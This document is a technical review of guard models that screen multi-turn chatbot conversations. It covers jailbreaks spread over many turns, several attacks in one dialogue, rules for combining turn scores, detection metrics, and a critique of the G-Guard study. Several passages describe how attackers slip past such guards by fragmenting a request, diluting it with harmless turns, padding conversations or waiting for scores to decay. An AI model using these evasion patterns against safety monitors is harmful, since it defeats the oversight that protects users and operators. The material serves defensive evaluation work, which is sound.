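# Guard models in long conversations: one attack spread over many turns and several attacks in one dialogue

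## Guard models and the two ways a conversation can be attacked

A guard model is a classifier that runs separately from an AI assistant and checks what passes between the assistant and a user. It takes in some text (a user's message, an answer, sometimes a whole conversation) along with a written safety policy, and outputs a label, usually "safe" or "unsafe". The company that runs the assistant decides what to do next. It may block the message, replace the answer with a refusal, or log the case for a person to review. Companies add guard models because an assistant's own safety training doesn't always work. Users find wordings that get the assistant to give help it would normally refuse, and researchers call such an attempt a jailbreak.

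Much of the current design of guard models goes back to Llama Guard, which Meta released in December 2023. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (*Llama Guard*, 2023) labelled 13,997 prompts and responses under a policy with six categories of harm, and fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter language model on three quarters of them. The model outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, after "unsafe", lists the categories that the text violates. Operators can use the probability of that first word as a score and set a threshold on it. Inan and colleagues treated judging user messages and judging assistant answers as separate tasks, because users mostly ask for information and assistants mostly supply it.

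The original Llama Guard's input format allowed a dialogue of many turns, where a turn is one message by the user or the assistant. But its fine-tuning data contained no long conversations, because each example used only the first human message of a source conversation, paired with a newly generated answer.

### Where the guard sits and what it reads

A guard can act before the assistant answers, after it answers, or both. The survey *SoK* (2025) adds a position in between, for detectors that read the assistant's internal signals while it processes the input.

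Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, argue for running the guard before the assistant answers. Once an assistant has produced harmful text, it may already have reached a screen, a log or a cache, and an assistant with access to tools can do something irreversible within a single reply. However, a guard that runs this early can't use evidence found only in the answer.

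Other designs wait longer to give a verdict so that they can use that evidence. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes what Anthropic calls an exchange classifier. It evaluates the incoming prompt alone, then evaluates the answer in small batches as the assistant generates it, each time using the preceding conversation as context. An answer that looks harmless on its own can be plainly harmful in light of the question. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes one model that labels the latest user query or the assistant's response given the dialogue so far, and a streaming model that labels an answer token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one).

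How much of the conversation should the guard get? Sheta and colleagues put the options on a single scale. Number the user turns $h_1, \dots, h_m$ and pick a window size $W$. At user turn $t$ the guard reads

$$h_{\max(1,\,t-W+1)}, \dots, h_t$$

With a window of $W=1$, the guard reads only the current turn. With $W=3$, at turn 7, it reads turns 5, 6 and 7. When $W$ reaches the length of the conversation, it reads the full history as one text. The guard produces a new score at every turn, so an aggregation rule (here, taking the highest) must combine these scores into one verdict on the conversation.

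The scale leaves out the assistant's replies. For comparison, Sheta and colleagues also ran Llama Guard without the replies, which they acknowledge is narrower than its intended use. A poor score under this restriction is weak evidence about how Llama Guard performs when an operator runs it normally.

A guard model may also receive a whole conversation but be asked to judge only its last message, so a claim that a guard "had the full history" does not establish that it was asked to judge that history. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* gives the instructions for Llama Guard 4, a later version with 12 billion parameters. The input contains the conversation, but the instructions request a verdict on "ONLY THE LAST" message of the user or the assistant. The operator must leave out the assistant's reply when checking a user's message and include both when checking the reply. *TRACE* (2026)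 describes an adaptation of Llama Guard 3 that supplies the whole conversation and tells the model to consider where the requests are heading, but the label still applies to the last message.

### One goal over many turns, or several goals

In a spread attack, a user pursues one harmful goal over several turns, each of which may look harmless alone. A several-attack dialogue contains two or more attacks with different harmful goals. *An attention-aware GNN-based input defender against multiturn jailbreak on LLMs* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) names both conditions.

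As a harmless example of the difference, suppose a household assistant's only rule is not to give away a surprise party. Goal A is to find out where the party will be, and Goal B is to find out what the present is. The table lists only user turns.

| User turn | Spread attack | Several-attack dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Background: a soup recipe | Background: a soup recipe |
| 2 | Fragment of goal A: which halls in town seat forty | Fragment of goal A: which halls in town seat forty |
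| 3 | Background: how long the soup keeps | Fragment of goal A: which hall the family rang last week |
| 4 | Fragment of goal A: which of those halls allow outside caterers | Background: how long the soup keeps |
| 5 | Background: a bread recipe | Fragment of goal B: which shops sent a parcel this week |
| 6 | Fragment of goal A: which hall the family rang last week | Fragment of goal B: what those shops sell for under fifty euros |

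A guard's window of three user turns never contains all three fragments of the spread attack at once, but it can contain each attack in full in the dialogue with several attacks. In real cases, the attacks in one dialogue may interleave, any of them may be a spread attack, and one may be a single blunt request.

Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, give the spread attack a formal counterpart, which they call conversational risk accumulation. Let $g(t_i)$ be a risk score for turn $i$ from that turn alone, where their "turn" is a user message together with its reply, and let $G(t_i \mid S_{1 \dots i-1})$ be a score that also uses everything earlier in the session $S$. A session qualifies if it violates the policy as a whole and

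$$\max_i g(t_i) < \tau \quad \text{while} \quad \max_i G(t_i \mid S_{1 \dots i-1}) \ge \theta$$

for a turn threshold $\tau$ and a session threshold $\theta$. With both thresholds at 0.5, turn scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3 next to history-based scores of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7 would satisfy it. A detector like $G$, which carries information from earlier turns into its judgment of the current one, is a stateful detector.

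This definition depends on the filter $g$, so a conversation that qualifies under one filter may not qualify under a better one. It also requires that some history-based score succeeds, which excludes any attack that no such score could catch.

Mishra and colleagues also distinguish fragmentation, where acceptable answers add up to a prohibited whole, from intent drift, where the session's goal shifts in small steps. A drifting conversation may end in an openly harmful request, which a guard that judges only the latest message could catch, but a fragmented one may never contain such a request.

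"Multi-turn jailbreak" is a looser term than either. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector trained on 48,339 jailbreak conversations. In 2,095 of them, the attacker breaks a harmful task into innocuous questions. Another 903 also have many turns, but only one turn is adversarial, so the attack isn't spread over the conversation.

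### Four ways to make a conversation longer

If all six messages in the table's spread attack example have the same length, half of the user's text belongs to the attack.

The attacker could split goal A into six fragments instead of three, so that there are more attack turns but each reveals less. Or the attacker could keep the three fragments and add six more questions about cooking, which lowers the attack's share of the text from a half to a quarter. If detection falls because of this lower share, the cause is dilution. The attacker could also keep the same number of turns but make each one longer. Adding goal B would raise the harmful share and also change the guard model's task, because one alarm would no longer cover both attacks.

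A detector can react quite differently to each of these. Hu and colleagues' detector keeps at most 256 tokens of each turn and only the 24 most recent turns, counting both speakers. If extra words make a turn longer than 256 tokens, the detector misses part of it. In a thirty-turn conversation, it misses the first six turns and any fragments of an attack they contain. Adding a second attack doesn't hide any text from the detector if the conversation stays within both limits.

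When one group reports that a detector works in long conversations and another reports that it fails, both may be right, because part of the disagreement in this field comes from researchers lengthening different things. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) surveyed 373 studies of language-model evaluation and safety in *EvalSafetyGap* and avoided comparing numbers across papers whose protocols measured different quantities. Comparisons of results on "long conversations" need the same caution.

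### What counts as a miss

Counting the attacks a guard model misses requires labeled data, and there are several defensible ways to label it. A label can apply to a single turn or to the whole conversation, record harmful intent or harmful content, and mark any attempted attack or only a successful one.

*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) treats intent and content as two independent yes-or-no labels over the full conversation. Intent means an attempt to cause or obtain harm, and content means that harmful material appears. A user who asks for a defamatory message about a coworker shows intent even if the assistant refuses. Asking for a summary of a public forum thread shows no intent, though the summary may repeat harassment from the thread. If both labels are positive because the assistant produced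 the harmful material, the safeguards have failed. A conversation that discusses harassment is still clean if both labels are negative.

In a three-turn version of the coworker case, the user collects details in the first two turns, asks outright for the defamatory message in the third, and gets a refusal. A guard that outputs "safe" throughout has missed the attack if the labels mark intent or attempts, but is correct if they mark content or successes. A guard that flags only the last request has caught the attack if scoring is by conversation. If scoring is by turn and all three requests are labelled harmful, it has caught one and missed two.

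Whether to label every attempted attack or only successful ones depends on the use. Berlin and Swanda point out that a consumer chatbot may only need to keep harmful content from the user, while a company's security team may want a record of every attempt. Readers can misinterpret a benchmark's results if they assume its labels mark attempts when they mark successes, or the reverse. Hu and colleagues note that datasets differ on which of the two a jailbreak label means. Their own training set counts a conversation as a jailbreak only if some assistant turn contains harmful content that the user obtained by manipulation. At test time, however, their detector does not receive the final assistant turn, so when only that turn would be harmful, the detector has to predict whether the attack will succeed.

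Scores also depend on how borderline cases are counted. Qwen3Guard has a middle label, "controversial", which an operator can count as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives F1 scores, a combined measure of precision and recall, for both modes. On ToxicChat, a set of user prompts, the 8-billion-parameter model scores 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On Aegis, another set, the same model scores higher in strict mode, with 91.4 against 76.0. Human annotators disagree too. In a study by Berlin and Swanda, three annotators using the same detailed definition failed to agree unanimously on intent at a rate of 301 per 1,000 conversations for non-violent crime and 23 per 1,000 for hate speech.

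### The measures

The first three rows below use a hypothetical test with 100 attacked and 900 harmless conversations, in which a guard flags 80 of the attacked ones and 45 of the harmless ones.

| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of attacks that the guard flags | 80 of 100, or 80% |
| Precision | Share of flags that fall on real attacks | 80 of 125, or 64% |
| False-positive rate | Share of harmless conversations that the guard flags | 45 of 900, or 5% |
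| AUC | Probability that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless conversation | Attacks score 0.9 and 0.4, harmless ones 0.5 and 0.2: the attack wins 3 of 4 pairs, so 0.75 |
| Turns-to-detection | Number of turns up to and including the first alarm | Scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 with a threshold of 0.5: 3 turns |

A guard's recall depends on whether we count conversations or attacks. Conversation recall is the share of attacked conversations in which the guard raises at least one alarm, and per-attack recall is the share of all attacks that the guard catches. If a guard sees 50 dialogues with two attacks in each and catches exactly one attack per dialogue, its conversation recall is 100% but its per-attack recall is 50%.

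Precision depends on how common attacks are, so precision measured on a benchmark is a poor guide to live traffic. Hu and colleagues report 92.1% recall, 95.9% precision and a 2.8% false-positive rate on a benchmark in which 41.7% of the conversations are jailbreaks. If one conversation in a thousand were an attack, and recall and false-positive rate stayed the same, the detector would catch about 92 of the 100 attacks in 100,000 conversations and raise about 2,800 false alarms. Its precision would be roughly 3%.

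AUC doesn't require choosing a threshold, and a score of 0.5 is chance. But a high AUC can come from differences unrelated to attacks, such as conversation length. Mishra and colleagues found that in CoSafe, a dataset of multi-turn attacks, every positive conversation has three user turns and every negative conversation has one, so counting messages gives a perfect AUC of 1.0. For that reason, every session in their own benchmark has eight user turns.

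Turns-to-detection also misses some attacks. Hu and colleagues set the value to infinity if the score never reaches the threshold, so an average over detected attacks leaves out the attacks that got through. When one dialogue contains several attacks, the count ends at the first alarm for all of them, even those that haven't started. In the party example, an alarm at user turn 3 of the several-attack dialogue comes before the user has asked anything about the present.

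## What scoring rules predict before any experiment

When a guard model scores the turns of a long conversation one at a time, the rule for combining the scores makes some arrangements of an attack easier to detect than others. This effect follows from arithmetic, whichever model produced the scores.

### The case where per-turn moderation has to fail

Mishra and colleagues' definition of conversational risk accumulation requires every turn to score below the turn threshold $\tau$. A guard that judges each turn alone and raises an alarm at $\tau$ therefore misses every case. In the earlier example, the turns scored 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3, and $\tau$ was 0.5.

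The operator could lower $\tau$ to 0.3. The guard would then catch this conversation, but it would also flag every harmless turn that scores 0.3 or more. How bad this trade is depends on how different attack turns look from harmless ones when the guard reads them singly. Hu and Wang (2026), in *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm*, prove a limit. They study systems in which several AI agents each contribute a fragment of a larger task, but the proof covers any rule that reads one fragment, so it applies to turns as well. Let $\varepsilon$ be the total variation distance between harmless turns and attack turns, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. Then, counting by turn,

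$$\text{recall} - \text{false-positive rate} \le \varepsilon$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.02 and the guard flags 5% of harmless turns, it can flag at most 7% of attack turns. The same limit applies to a larger or better-trained guard that reads only the same single turn.

Combining the alarms doesn't remove the limit. Suppose the guard flags a conversation when any of its $m$ turns triggers an alarm, and let $a$ be the false-positive rate per turn. Hu and Wang show that conversation recall is then at most $m(a + \varepsilon)$. For five turns, with $a = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 0.02$, the bound is 15%, and 5 of those percentage points come from the false-positive rate. The bound does not apply to a rule that adds up the scores or to a guard that reads several turns together.

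### Four ways to combine turn scores

Write $s_1, \dots, s_m$ for the turn scores. The last column applies each rule to the scores 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3.

| Rule | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | $\max_i s_i$ | 0.30 |
| Mean | $\frac{1}{m}\sum_i s_i$ | 0.27 |
| Sum | $\sum_i s_i$ | 0.80 |
| Decaying sum | $R_t = \lambda R_{t-1} + s_t$, with $R_0 = 0$ and $0 \le \lambda \le 1$ | 0.67 after turn 3, for $\lambda = 0.8$ |

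Under the maximum rule, one harmful turn is enough to flag a conversation, but so is one harmless turn that the guard misjudges. Sheta and colleagues chose this rule for their windows because a single successful jailbreak turn already counts as a failure in deployment. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026), which scores the steps of AI agents, uses the 95th percentile of the step scores to reduce false alarms from single steps. It avoids the mean because averaging can hide a short peak.

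Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, objects to averaging on other grounds. If every turn scores 0.5, the average is 0.5 after one turn and after twenty, so it does not reflect persistence. No weighted average can exceed the highest turn score, so at the same threshold the mean misses every conversation that the maximum misses. Corll concludes that averaging is unsuitable for conversations with many turns. The proof is correct, but the conclusion assumes one threshold for all lengths. If turn scores are roughly independent, the average of twenty harmless turns varies much less than the score of one harmless turn. An average of 0.5 over twenty turns is then stronger evidence of an attack than a single score of 0.5, and an operator can use that evidence by setting a separate threshold for each length. The mean and the sum rank conversations of equal length identically.

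Corll's own formula starts from the highest turn score and adds 0.45 times the share of turns that match some suspicious pattern. It also adds points for matching several kinds of pattern, for steadily rising scores and for near-repeated messages. It blocks at 0.7. Four turns that all match the same pattern at 0.5 score 0.95, while a single match worth 0.3 among four turns scores 0.41. Because the formula uses a share, an attacker can lower the score by adding turns that match nothing. Three matching turns worth 0.5 each score 0.95 on their own, 0.725 in a conversation of six turns and 0.65 in one of nine, which passes.

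With fixed weights and a fixed threshold, a small change in the factor can also raise recall sharply. When Corll raised the factor from 0.375 to 0.4 on the validation data, recall rose from 77.4% to 89.8%, because the scores of attacks that matched a pattern worth 0.3 in every turn rose from 0.675 to exactly 0.7.

The sum has no such ceiling, but harmless turns add to it too. If they score 0.1 on average, eight of them reach the same 0.8 as the three attack turns in the table. An operator can deal with this by subtracting what harmless turns normally contribute. In *SafeDream* (2026), the rule is

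$$G_t = \max(0,\; G_{t-1} + \Lambda_t - \kappa), \qquad G_0 = 0$$

where $\Lambda_t$ is the turn's risk score expressed as log-odds and $\kappa$ is the average log-odds in harmless conversations. Suppose $\kappa$ is −3, which corresponds to a risk of about 5%. A turn with a risk of 12% has log-odds of −2 and adds 1. Three such turns in a row bring $G$ to 3, though none of them looks alarming alone. Because $G$ can't fall below zero, a long harmless opening doesn't earn the attacker any credit. Harmless turns between the fragments can still drain it. Statisticians have proved that this method, known as CUSUM, detects a change with the least delay for a given rate of false alarms, but the proof assumes a single lasting change, and an attacker who alternates fragments with small talk does not produce one.

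In *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much the baseline matters. They added up the changes in an AI agent's internal activations after each new piece of context, and set the alarm threshold on harmless runs. On a benchmark where every turn advances the attack, this plain sum caught every attack on all six models. On another, where only about 1.8 of 6.7 steps contain injected instructions, it caught between 7% and 40%. Harmless steps had shifted the total so much that it peaked at the first step in 17% to 100% of attacked runs, depending on the model. They then changed the scoring direction so that harmless steps contribute zero on average, and removed the main directions in which those steps vary. Detection on the sparse benchmark rose to between 60% and 85%. On one model, correcting the average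 alone brought the AUC to only 0.750, and also removing one direction raised it to 0.912.

The decaying sum limits how long old scores count. With $\lambda = 0$ it uses only the current turn, and with $\lambda = 1$ it is the ordinary running sum. At $\lambda = 0.8$, a score from five turns ago counts for about a third of its original value. Mishra and colleagues suggest a similar decay for old disclosures in very long sessions. However, an attacker can exploit the decay by waiting between fragments until the earlier scores have faded.

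### How false alarms grow with length

Under the maximum, each additional harmless turn is another chance of a false alarm. If turns are independent and the guard flags a harmless turn with probability $a$, it flags a harmless conversation of $m$ turns with probability

$$1 - (1 - a)^m$$

| Turns | Harmless conversations flagged if $a$ = 1% | Value of $a$ that keeps this at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
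| 5 | 5% | 1.02% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.51% |
| 50 | 39% | 0.10% |

A guard with a low error rate on single messages can therefore be unusable on long conversations. Hu and Wang note that a per-turn false-alarm rate of about $1/m$ produces false alarms in roughly 63% of harmless conversations of $m$ turns. To avoid this, the operator must raise the threshold as conversations get longer, which makes the guard miss more attacks.

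### A worked example with one attack

The numbers below are illustrative, not measured. Suppose that harmless turn scores are independent and follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). An attack adds a total of 2.5 standard deviations to the scores, which the attacker can put in one turn or divide evenly among turns. The operator scores each conversation once, after it ends, and sets the threshold for each scoring rule and conversation length so that 5% of harmless conversations trigger an alarm.

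If the conversation has only one turn, the threshold is 1.64, and the guard catches the attack about 80% of the time. With ten turns, the threshold for the maximum score is 2.57. The sum of ten harmless scores has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.16, so its threshold is 5.20.

| Arrangement of the attack | Maximum catches | Sum catches |
|---|---|---|
| One turn, alone | 80% | 80% |
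| Evenly over 5 turns | 16% | 30% |
| Evenly over 10 turns | 10% | 20% |
| One turn out of 10 | 50% | 20% |
| One turn out of 50 | 32% | 10% |

Spreading the attack over many turns hurts both rules, but it hurts the maximum more. When the attacker divides the attack over ten turns, each turn's score rises by only 0.25, and the total variation distance between an attack turn and a harmless one is about 0.10. Hu and Wang's bound then implies that a rule that uses only one of these turns can flag attack turns at most about 10 percentage points more often than harmless turns. The sum has a larger gap for whole conversations, flagging 20% of attacks and 5% of harmless conversations, because it combines weak evidence from all ten turns.

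When the attack is concentrated in one turn, the order reverses and the maximum outperforms the sum. In ten-turn conversations, the maximum catches half of these attacks. The sum catches 20% however the attacker arranges them, since only the total matters. Adding harmless turns around the same attack lowers detection under both rules, because each one adds noise to the sum and forces a higher threshold for the maximum.

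The mean would give the same results as the sum here, because every comparison is between conversations of equal length. With a decaying sum, detection depends on when the attack occurs. With $\lambda = 0.8$ and a single reading at turn ten, the decaying sum catches 26% of attacks spread over the last five turns but only 9% of attacks spread over the first five.

*Global testing under sparse alternatives* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2010) analyses the general version of this trade-off, in which a few of $p$ measurements carry a signal. A test based on the sum of squares is close to optimal when at least about $\sqrt{p}$ measurements carry it, and the maximum is optimal when at most about $p^{1/4}$ do. For 10,000 measurements, these limits are 100 and 10. Between these limits, both tests fall short, and a method called higher criticism does better. It compares the number of measurements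 above a threshold with the number expected by chance, over a range of thresholds. These results hold in the limit of large $p$, so they give no exact cut-off for a conversation of ten turns.

A similar pattern appears in scoring AI agents for failures instead of attacks. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) compares the maximum, the mean, the mean of the three highest and the last of the step scores on 13 datasets. The maximum is best or tied for best on only three. Pooling several high scores helps on arithmetic problems, where a wrong answer affects many steps slightly. The maximum still works well on agent tasks, where the single step at which the agent gives up outweighs the rest of the run.

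### Several attacks in one conversation

Now suppose a ten-turn conversation contains two or more separate attacks. Each attack takes up one turn and raises that turn's score by the full 2.5 standard deviations. The thresholds stay the same.

| Attacks in ten turns | Maximum: at least one alarm | Sum: alarm | Maximum: chance of flagging a given attack | Maximum: chance of flagging all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
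| 1 | 50% | 20% | 47% | 47% |
| 2 | 73% | 47% | 47% | 22% |
| 3 | 86% | 77% | 47% | 11% |
| 5 | 96% | 99% | 47% | 2% |

Conversation recall under the maximum rises from 50% to 96% because each added attack gives the guard another chance to raise at least one alarm. The same arithmetic produces false alarms in long harmless conversations. The guard does not get better at recognising a given attack, since its chance of detection depends on its own turn and the threshold, not on the other attacks. With two attacks, the guard flags an average of 0.95 attacks per conversation, and in about half of the conversations it flags exactly one, which conversation recall counts as a success.

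Additional attacks help the sum in a different way, because they all add to the same total. With five attacks in ten turns, the signal is no longer sparse, and the sum catches slightly more conversations than the maximum. But an alarm from the sum applies to the whole conversation. Arias-Castro and colleagues make the same point about their sum-of-squares test, which can detect a signal without locating it. Per-attack recall is therefore undefined for the sum unless a rule is added to assign the alarm to particular turns. Wang and colleagues add such a rule, which picks the step that contributes most to the total. With two attacks, it would identify only one.

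A guard can correctly flag an attacked conversation because of an alarm on a harmless turn. With one attack, the table gives a detection rate of 50% for the conversation but 47% for the attack itself, and the difference comes from alarms on harmless turns in the same conversation. The difference is small here, but such alarms can account for every detection. On one of the models that Wang and colleagues tested, their uncorrected sum flagged four attacked runs, and all four alarms came before the attack had started.

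### Where real conversations depart from the example

The turns of a real conversation share a topic and a writer, so their scores are not independent. In *Beyond Unsafe Detection*, Subramanian, Islam and Khan (2026) tested a model that marks suspicious user turns. On 587 harmless conversations that they had designed to look risky, it marked 19.8% of the 3,683 user turns. Conversations averaged 6.3 user turns, so if the marks were independent, roughly 75% of conversations would have at least one. The measured share was 42.2%, which is what about two and a half independent turns per conversation would produce, because the marks were clustered. Part of this clustering may come from the model's design, since it uses the surrounding conversation when it scores each turn.

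With clustering, the maximum's false alarms grow more slowly as the conversation gets longer, so the operator can keep a lower threshold. But clustering makes the sum less effective, because the sum of harmless scores varies more. If every pair of turn scores in the worked example had a correlation of 0.2, the sum of ten harmless scores would vary much more, and the sum would catch 12% of attacks instead of 20%.

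The example also assumes that splitting an attack preserves its total signal. In the surprise-party conversation, a question about which halls seat forty people may score no higher than a harmless question. If every fragment scores that low, a different rule for combining the scores won't reveal the attack. A guard can detect it only by reading the fragments together and scoring them as a whole.

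An attacker who knows the rule can choose the arrangement it detects least often. Against the maximum in a ten-turn conversation, spreading the attack cuts detection from 50% to 10%. Against the sum, spreading the attack doesn't reduce detection, but padding the conversation to fifty turns also lowers it to 10%. An operator could run both rules and split the false-alarm allowance equally between them. In ten-turn conversations, the pair would catch at least 39% of concentrated attacks and between 12% and 17% of evenly spread ones, so the attacker's best option would be only slightly less effective. Real attackers may also reword their messages to lower the scores, but Sheta and colleagues explicitly exclude attackers who optimise against the detector's score from their study.

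The calculations also treat the conversation as a finished record. A guard that checks a running sum after every turn has more chances to raise a false alarm than one that checks only at the end, so it needs a higher threshold. If the first alarm ends the conversation, the order of the attacks matters. Under the maximum rule, the first of two attacks gets past the guard 53% of the time whether or not alarms end the conversation. The second also gets past 53% of the time if the conversation always continues, but about 28% of the time if an alarm on the first attack would have ended it. If the conversation ends before the second attack, the operator can't tell from the logs whether the guard would have caught it.

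## A study that set up both conditions

Going by the worked examples, a guard should catch fewer attacks when the attacker spreads each one over more turns, and extra attacks in one dialogue should make at least one alarm more likely. Checking this would require running one detector on two series of conversations, one for each condition. Huang and colleagues set up both conditions in July 2025 to test G-Guard, a stateful detector that reads only the user's queries and judges each before the assistant answers. They measured detection for the spread attack, but for several attacks in one conversation they plotted how fast G-Guard runs.

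### How G-Guard connects one query to another

G-Guard turns the conversation into a graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by links. For each new query, it extracts the entities mentioned, including harmful keywords, then creates a node for the query and links it to a node for each entity. It merges this graph with the one from earlier turns, so queries that mention the same entity are connected through it. In the surprise-party example, all three questions about halls would link to one "hall" node, however many recipes came between them.

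The next step is retrieval. G-Guard has a list of short single-turn questions, each labelled harmful or harmless, and searches it for the question closest to what the user has been asking across the conversation. It represents each query $i$ as a vector $v_i$ (a list of numbers that encodes meaning), and an attention layer assigns each query a weight $\alpha_i$. From these, G-Guard computes one average for the conversation and retrieves the labelled question $s^*$ with the most similar vector:

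$$v_{\text{agg}} = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i, \qquad s^* = \arg\max_{s \in S} \frac{v_{\text{agg}} \cdot v_s}{\lVert v_{\text{agg}} \rVert \, \lVert v_s \rVert}$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

The retrieval step depends heavily on the attention layer's weights. In a simplified example, suppose every question about halls has the vector (1, 0) and every question about cooking has the vector (0, 1). The list contains one question of each kind, with the hall question labelled harmful and the cooking question labelled harmless. In a conversation with three queries of each kind, equal weights give an average of (0.5, 0.5). Its similarity to both labelled questions is 0.71, so either one could be retrieved. If the attention layer puts 90% of the weight on the hall queries, the average is (0.9, 0.1), and its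 similarity to the harmful question rises to 0.99. A good attention layer can therefore protect the retrieval step from dilution by harmless queries.

G-Guard then adds the retrieved question to the graph as a labelled node, with text that begins "It is harmful" or "It is benign". It links this node to the query node and weights the link by their similarity. Finally, a graph neural network classifies the current query as harmful or harmless. The network repeatedly updates each node using the nodes linked to it. After two rounds, information from an early query can reach the current one through an entity they share. The verdict applies only to the current query, but the whole conversation can influence it.

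The graph grows with every turn, so G-Guard limits how much of it the network processes. Once the number of nodes passes a set threshold, it keeps only the nodes tied to the queries with the highest attention weights. These weights change as the conversation continues. In an example from Huang and colleagues, the second query has a weight of 0.9 when it arrives, so G-Guard keeps its entities. When the third query arrives, the second query's weight drops to 0.1, and G-Guard leaves out three entities that only the second query mentioned.

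G-Guard, unlike a detector with a fixed window such as Hu and colleagues', could keep a fragment from the first turn of a very long conversation if the attention layer still scores it as relevant. This is a sensible design for a spread attack, because the guard needs the early fragments later. But each fragment looks harmless alone, so the attention layer has to score its relevance based on how it relates to the other queries.

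### The test data

Huang and colleagues built their tests from three sets of single-turn questions. Two came from HarmBench and JailbreakBench, public collections that other researchers use to test jailbreaks. Huang and colleagues expanded the 400 questions in these two sets, 300 harmful and 100 harmless, into 1,515 "multi-turn questions". For the third set, they had ChatGPT-4o write 600 questions about illegal activities, half of them harmful, and expanded these into 3,000. They generated the attacks with ActorAttack, an automated method that approaches a harmful request through harmless-looking follow-up questions.

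It is unclear what counts as one "multi-turn question." The 3,000 could be separate conversations, five for each original question, or individual queries from 600 conversations of five queries each. Huang and colleagues define recall as the share of harmful "instances" that a detector classifies correctly, which is consistent with either possibility. The difference affects how to interpret the false-positive rate, as shown below.

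They compared G-Guard with Llama Guard 3, the open-source moderation model WildGuard, and ChatGPT-4o's own safety behaviour. ChatGPT-4o is an assistant, so they sent it the queries and checked whether it produced harmful answers. They gave Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard only the user's side of the conversation.

### What the results imply

Each cell gives accuracy, precision and recall, in that order. Accuracy is the share of all instances, harmful and harmless, that a detector classifies correctly.

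| Detector | HarmBench | JailbreakBench | ChatGPT-generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 0.07 / 1 / 0.07 | 0.49 / 0.33 / 0.01 | 0.38 / 0.9 / 0.06 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0.5 / 0 / 0 | 0.35 / 0 / 0 |
| WildGuard | 0.02 / 1 / 0.02 | 0.5 / 0 / 0 | 0.36 / 1 / 0.01 |
| G-Guard without retrieval | 1 / 1 / 1 | 0.53 / 0.52 / 0.71 | 0.80 / 0.80 / 0.87 |
| G-Guard | 1 / 1 / 1 | 0.76 / 0.75 / 0.79 | 0.96 / 1 / 0.96 |

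The perfect scores on HarmBench could come from an excellent detector or from one that flags everything, because the set almost certainly contains only attacks. On such a set, flagging everything gives 1 for accuracy, precision and recall. Llama Guard 3 caught no attacks there and had an accuracy of 0, whereas any harmless conversation it left unflagged would have raised its accuracy above 0.

JailbreakBench is more informative because it includes harmless conversations. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard both have a recall of 0 and an accuracy of 0.5 on it. A guard that flags nothing is right only about the harmless conversations, so an accuracy of 0.5 means that half of the test set is harmless. G-Guard's three figures independently imply almost the same split, with attacks making up about 51%.

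Huang and colleagues do not report a false-positive rate, but it follows from this balance. If half of the instances are attacks, accuracy is the average of recall and the share of harmless instances that pass, which gives

$$\text{false-positive rate} = 1 + \text{recall} - 2 \times \text{accuracy}$$

This is $1 + 0.79 - 1.52 = 0.27$ for G-Guard and $1 + 0.71 - 1.06 = 0.65$ for the version without retrieval. Working from precision instead of accuracy gives 26% and 66%, which agree with these figures to within rounding.

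On JailbreakBench, G-Guard without retrieval flags 71% of attacks and about 65% of harmless instances, so the entity graph alone barely separates the two classes. Its accuracy is 0.53, close to that of the guards that flag nothing. Adding retrieval helps mainly by reducing false positives, cutting their rate by about 38 percentage points while raising recall by 8.

Even with retrieval, a false-positive rate of 27% is far too high for a guard that blocks messages automatically. It is roughly ten times the 2.8% that Hu and colleagues report for their detector, though on different data. If 27% is the rate per query and errors are independent, G-Guard would flag 79% of harmless five-query conversations and 96% of ten-query ones. Errors in real conversations cluster, so the true shares would be lower, but still above 27%.

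On the ChatGPT-generated set, G-Guard appears much stronger, with hardly any false alarms, but the figures for this set are slightly inconsistent. The results for Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard imply that about 65% of the instances are attacks. With that share, G-Guard's precision and recall should give an accuracy of about 0.97 instead of the reported 0.96, and the version without retrieval should have about 0.77 instead of 0.80. These gaps are too small to change the ranking, but they leave the false-positive rate without retrieval uncertain, at 33% if calculated from accuracy and 40% if from precision.

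### Why the other guards caught almost nothing

The recall of 0 for Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard is weak evidence of how they handle spread attacks in normal use, because Huang and colleagues left out the assistant's answers, as Sheta and colleagues did for Llama Guard. ActorAttack keeps the user's questions harmless in appearance, so much of the evidence of an attack may be in those answers. *SafeDream* similarly explains that guards that evaluate each turn independently are weak because they can detect an attack only after harmful content has appeared. A guard that isn't given the assistant's answers may never receive that content.

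It is also unclear whether the two guards read the user's queries one at a time or all joined together. If they read them one at a time, Mishra and colleagues' definition guarantees their failure, because no single turn reaches the threshold. Failure on the joined queries would be more surprising, and better evidence of how well the guards can follow a conversation.

The comparison is also uneven because the detectors operate at different false-positive rates. G-Guard flags 27% of harmless instances on JailbreakBench, while the two guards flag roughly none. A fair test would lower Llama Guard's threshold until it also flagged 27% of harmless instances, and then compare recall. Flagging instances at random at that rate would catch 27% of the attacks. G-Guard catches 79% of them, so it does distinguish attacks from harmless instances in this test, but how far it outperforms a retuned Llama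 Guard is unknown.

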